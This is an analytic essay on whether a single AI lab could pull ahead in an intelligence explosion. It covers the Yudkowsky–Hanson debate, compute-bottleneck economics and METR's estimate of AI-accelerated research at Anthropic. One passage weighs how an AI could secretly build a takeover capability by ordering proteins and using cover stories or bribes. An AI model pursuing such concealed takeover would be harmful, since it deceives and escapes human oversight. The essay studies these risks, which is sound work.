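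Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, the need for accumulated knowledge and for parts made by many specialised companies would stop a single laboratory from getting far ahead of the rest. But DeepMind had built a stronger player by discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go and simplifying its design. Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, still uses the example.

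Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a fine addition to these tools but doubted that it was the last one anyone would need. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, whose details matter more than the architecture. He wanted evidence from systems with abilities as broad as the world economy, and conceded that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

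Yudkowsky had suggested that other companies might be unable to build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Less than seven months later, in May 2018, Facebook released its own version, along with the code, and it also beat top professionals. As Yudkowsky said, a simple design had made centuries of human skill obsolete in days, but it did not keep DeepMind ahead for long.

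### General models that rivals can copy

The broad systems that Hanson asked for now exist, and their breadth supports Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky had described the future Hanson thought most likely as a large population of specialist AIs, each competent only in its own field, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. In 2019 Hanson still thought that most of the value lay in tools that are not fully general. Companies have instead built single models that write software, prove theorems and discuss medicine. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already repeated the pattern. He pointed out that a simple standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs, even without extra training for each task.

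Hanson was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about where AI's ability would come from. In 2011 he predicted that future superintelligences would be broadly capable mainly because they had vast mental content and computing resources, and that architecture would add only a little. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that a well-designed mind would need little data. Today's models learn from trillions of words on enormous numbers of chips.

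Most of them also use some form of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The transformer is the strongest example of the kind of big architectural idea Yudkowsky expected. But it did not give Google a lasting lead, because OpenAI used the published design to overtake Google in language models.

Shared designs removed much of the barrier to trade that Yudkowsky had described, and language removed more of it. An AI can pass on a skill by writing examples that an AI with a different internal design can learn from. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that anyone who expected such sharing would have to make the case for it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made models from Alibaba and Meta much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 text examples that its own models had generated.

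Several leading AI companies now have models of similar ability. Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #195*, the 19 November issue of a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of ability and was three points behind on another. So far, spillovers have worked much as Hanson said they would. Yudkowsky could answer that his argument concerns what happens once an AI improves itself without people, which none does yet.

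### The forecast of centuries

Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts he still thought it was at least a century away. His 2008 estimate was shorter, at less than a century, but it also covered copied brains, which he expected to come before software written from scratch.

Hanson based the forecast on how much progress experienced AI researchers said they had seen in their own fields, and on his view that progress rarely comes in big jumps. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it was no bigger than other jumps in the previous seventy years of computing.

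This forecast has aged very badly. It has not strictly failed, because AI does not yet do everything that people can do. But AI now solves problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and progress would have to almost stop for Hanson to be right.

His argument about locality can still hold despite this, because AI might arrive early but in many companies at once. However, Hanson expected slow progress partly because he thought people would have to improve thousands of modules one by one, and his argument about locality shares that premise. But training a single large model improves many abilities together, which also makes it easier for one project to pull ahead in many areas at once. His argument about locality now depends less on the number of modules and more on how quickly rivals catch up.

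### What a three-month lead is worth

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly abilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so the lag depends on the skill.

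The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so their true lead is longer. If a company uses a model privately for two months before selling it, an open-weight model three months behind the public version is five months behind the company.

The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is improving. If ability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is better by a factor of

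2^(L/D)

The evaluator METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.8. If ability doubled every month, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 8, and a five-month lead to a factor of 32. A three-month lead would give the thousandfold advantage in the illustration only if ability doubled about every nine days. These factors are only a rough guide, because doubling the length of the tasks an AI can complete is not the same as doubling its power over the world.

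They also assume that the lag stays the same while growth speeds up. The lag might shrink, because followers can use AI to catch up faster. It might also grow if the leader stopped selling its best models, since rivals could no longer study them or train on their output. As Hanson pointed out in 2014, a leader that does this gives up the income from its discoveries, so it must pay for its computers some other way.

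## Where the objections meet: can one laboratory speed up its own AI research?

Kelly and Hanson both treated intelligence as one input among several, so a mind with plenty of it could still get stuck without the others. Kelly thought the missing input was experimental results, while Hanson thought it was the tools, products and discoveries of everyone else.

Kelly or Hanson could be right even if the other is wrong, but a single AI can take over the world in a week only if both are wrong. Suppose that experiments stay slow, but one company owns every good laboratory and keeps its results secret. Kelly would be right that little happens overnight, but Hanson would be wrong, because over thirty years the company could leave the rest of the world behind. Now suppose that simulations become so reliable that nobody needs experiments, and that every discovery is on sale within a day. Cures and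 machines would arrive in a rush, which Kelly said could not happen, but everyone would get them at about the same time, as Hanson expected.

### The week-old box

Hanson came closest to Kelly's argument on 2 December 2008, in the comments under his post "Whither Manufacturing?". The post questioned the popular idea that advanced nanotechnology would give every home a fridge-sized machine that could make anything on demand. Hanson thought much production might stay in large, distant plants. He also remarked that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality.

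In the comments he added that an AI would find it harder to build the equipment for a takeover unnoticed if manufacturing was less local. Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that most laboratories already ordered their proteins from outside suppliers. Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why it would, since ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, are fairly general factories and can copy themselves.

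Hanson answered that he was only pointing out how much intelligence this assumed. A "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

Hanson usually objected that a newcomer lacks the world's accumulated tools. Here he asked how the AI could know so much, as Kelly had two months earlier. If manufacturers can't explain why their products come out well, the AI can't read the explanation anywhere and would have to find it by trial and error. Yudkowsky's ribosome example shows that a tiny factory could multiply without a world economy behind it. But a ribosome builds whatever its instructions specify, so the AI would still have to know which instructions work.

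### Experiments that run on chips

Both critics' objections are harder to apply to AI research, because the work happens inside one firm and the experiments don't have to wait for animals to age. A researcher can test a new training method by training a model with it and comparing the result with a model trained the old way. The experiment bottleneck (the limit that the speed of testing sets on progress) is then mostly a shortage of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Hanson's objection applies to the same shortage, because a laboratory gets its chips from a worldwide industry that it cannot speed up just by thinking.

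Economists have a standard formula for combining two such inputs:

Y = [0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of thinking, whether done by people or AIs, and Y is the pace of progress in AI software. All three equal 1 today. ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when it is negative, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Y = √(K·L), and Y has no upper limit.

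Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed. With 100 times as much thinking, L^ρ falls to about 0.4. The average of 0.4 and 1 is 0.7, and 0.7^(−5) is about 6, so progress is six times as fast. With unlimited thinking, L^ρ falls to zero, and progress reaches its ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. The next table shows how much thinking each speed-up requires, as a multiple of today's amount, if compute stays fixed.

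| ρ | Twice the pace | Four times | Ten times | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 27 | about 800 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 5.2 | about 117 | impossible | 5.7 |

Epoch AI argued that an explosion driven by software alone would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold if ρ were about −0.4, a value that corresponds to an estimate from American manufacturing. It admitted that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

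In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) of the research group Forethought replied to Epoch that factories are a poor guide. The manufacturing studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson found it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

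He thought the most likely value of ρ was between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute hardly matters at first but might matter a great deal later. He put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as an improvement, within a year and without more hardware, worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the formula by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a normal employee. If ρ is about −0.4, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences would make Bob's work only a few times faster. Yet today's companies, using the same chips, are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. The formula's ceiling on the speedup therefore depends on which moment one chooses as the starting point, and nobody has shown that thinking and compute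 are in balance today.

### Large experiments and small ones

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies responded to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can use chips in place of people will buy much more compute per employee. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

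Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which makes thinking and compute strong substitutes. The estimate was −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. The estimates differ because a unit of compute had become much cheaper, while the largest models had grown so fast that an experiment at their size had become more expensive.

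Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they concede that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

Still, the disagreement is now fairly precise. It is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Davidson argues that they can. The largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-full-size experiments than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed down.

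A great deal hangs on the answer. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with the equation

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F combines compute and thinking by the formula above. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier, and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AIs can do the research, better algorithms let a company run more of them, so L grows with A.

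If thinking can replace compute, F grows too, and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. If it can't, fixed compute limits F, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI. They find this fairly implausible, so they think a software explosion depends on whether thinking can replace compute.

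AI research may also have bottlenecks other than compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In such a model, running more copies of an AI is different from having an AI that can do more of the tasks.

### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024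 and October 2025.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

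The estimated speed-up also depends on the choice of starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the figures Anthropic gave in April 2026 for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Growth had risen by a factor of 1.86 if the speed-up began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began one model later.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Kelly's argument gives reason to look for such a bottleneck, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't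 check METR's finding. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently takes Hanson's spillovers seriously enough to try to prevent them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI, and where the compute goes. It estimated, using ratings by Anthropic's own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure measures who does the work, and a company can hand a quarter of its work to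 AI without finishing all of it much sooner.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, shows how AI can make researchers much more productive while speeding up research by less. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under the simplest economic model, each researcher would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if coding used to take half their time and AI helped with nothing else.

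Research also needs compute. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour speeds up progress only about 1.8 times. The 2.8 figure may itself be too high, because AI writes wordier code than people do and makes it easy to write code that hardly anyone needs.

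Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from METR's doubling to how much help researchers must be getting. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

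Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but such reports can be unreliable. Kwa recalls a METR trial from the previous year in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers several times faster, their employer has a strong reason to give them several times as much compute for experiments. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of their combined effect under Greenblatt's formula, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

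For an intelligence explosion, the source of the extra chips matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An acceleration that needs ever more chips from outside does not meet this definition, however much AI contributes to it. This holds even if one credits AI for the compute as well, on the grounds that the extra chips would have been underused without it.

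### What a doubling can mean

METR's doubling, taken at face value, is consistent with both a process about to hit a ceiling and one about to explode. With fixed compute, ten times as much thinking speeds up progress 3.2 times if ρ is 0, 2.8 times if it is −0.2, and 2.4 times if it is −0.4. More thinking could speed up progress without limit if ρ is 0, but if ρ is −0.4, progress can never reach six times today's pace. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or nearer 3, so its measurement can't distinguish between these cases.

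The next doubling would be more informative, because going from twice to four times the original pace requires another fourfold increase in thinking if ρ is 0, but more than a twentyfold increase if ρ is −0.4. We would still have to allow for growth in compute, which Kwa puts at a tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 each year without any help from AI.

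Progress has also sped up before without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies were turning to models trained to reason step by step. METR's baseline begins at about that point, so its new doubling comes on top of the earlier one. Evidently, a powerful new technique can double the pace once, and the pace can then stay at that level for a year or more.

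On the other hand, an explosion would also begin with a single doubling. In Yudkowsky's example of chip engineers who run on their own chips, the first doubling takes an ordinary eighteen months. Cotra adds that each new idea takes more work than the last, so a laboratory whose compute grows no faster than before can keep up a doubled pace only if its AI help keeps growing. She thinks that help could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

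That extrapolation assumes no ceiling is near, which the public evidence does not establish. The same evidence counts against Kelly's advice to relax, since at least one company's research seems to have sped up a great deal within a year. It counts less against Hanson. A laboratory that moves at twice its rivals' pace gains a year of their progress every year, provided they neither copy its methods nor speed up themselves. That is a serious advantage, but far short of overtaking the whole world in a week.

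### Skills that need practice in the world

METR's finding concerns tasks with clear answers. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a laboratory could keep getting better at such tasks without producing an AI that is good at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

Reed begins from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of actual programs, so a model can learn from the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Nobody has posted a full record of how to close an investment deal or negotiate with a militia. Reed argues that learning more from each example would not help if there are no examples.

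He doubts that simulation can fill the gap. An AI inside a datacentre would have to use a test to judge whether its successor had become better at, say, winning elections, and it could not check whether the test was any good. Programming already has this problem, as human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts. In a market, some of the information does not exist until customers can buy or refuse the product.

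This is Kelly's argument applied to skills instead of scientific facts. It is most convincing for politics and business, where success depends on how other people react, and less so for mathematics or chip design, where a computer can check much of the work. One reply is that an AI could learn a job very quickly after leaving the datacentre, as a clever new employee does. Reed answers that AI researchers could not develop such a fast learner without varied real problems to test it on. He may be right, but the leading laboratories already sell their models to many kinds of businesses, so they are not short of real problems.

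Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible. He expects it to come through slow and expensive use of AI across the economy, which would make it hard for one company to build in private. The company would also need data that belongs to others, such as a manufacturer's production data or Ukraine's data on which drones work in battle. Reed thinks the owners of such data have much more bargaining power than they realise.
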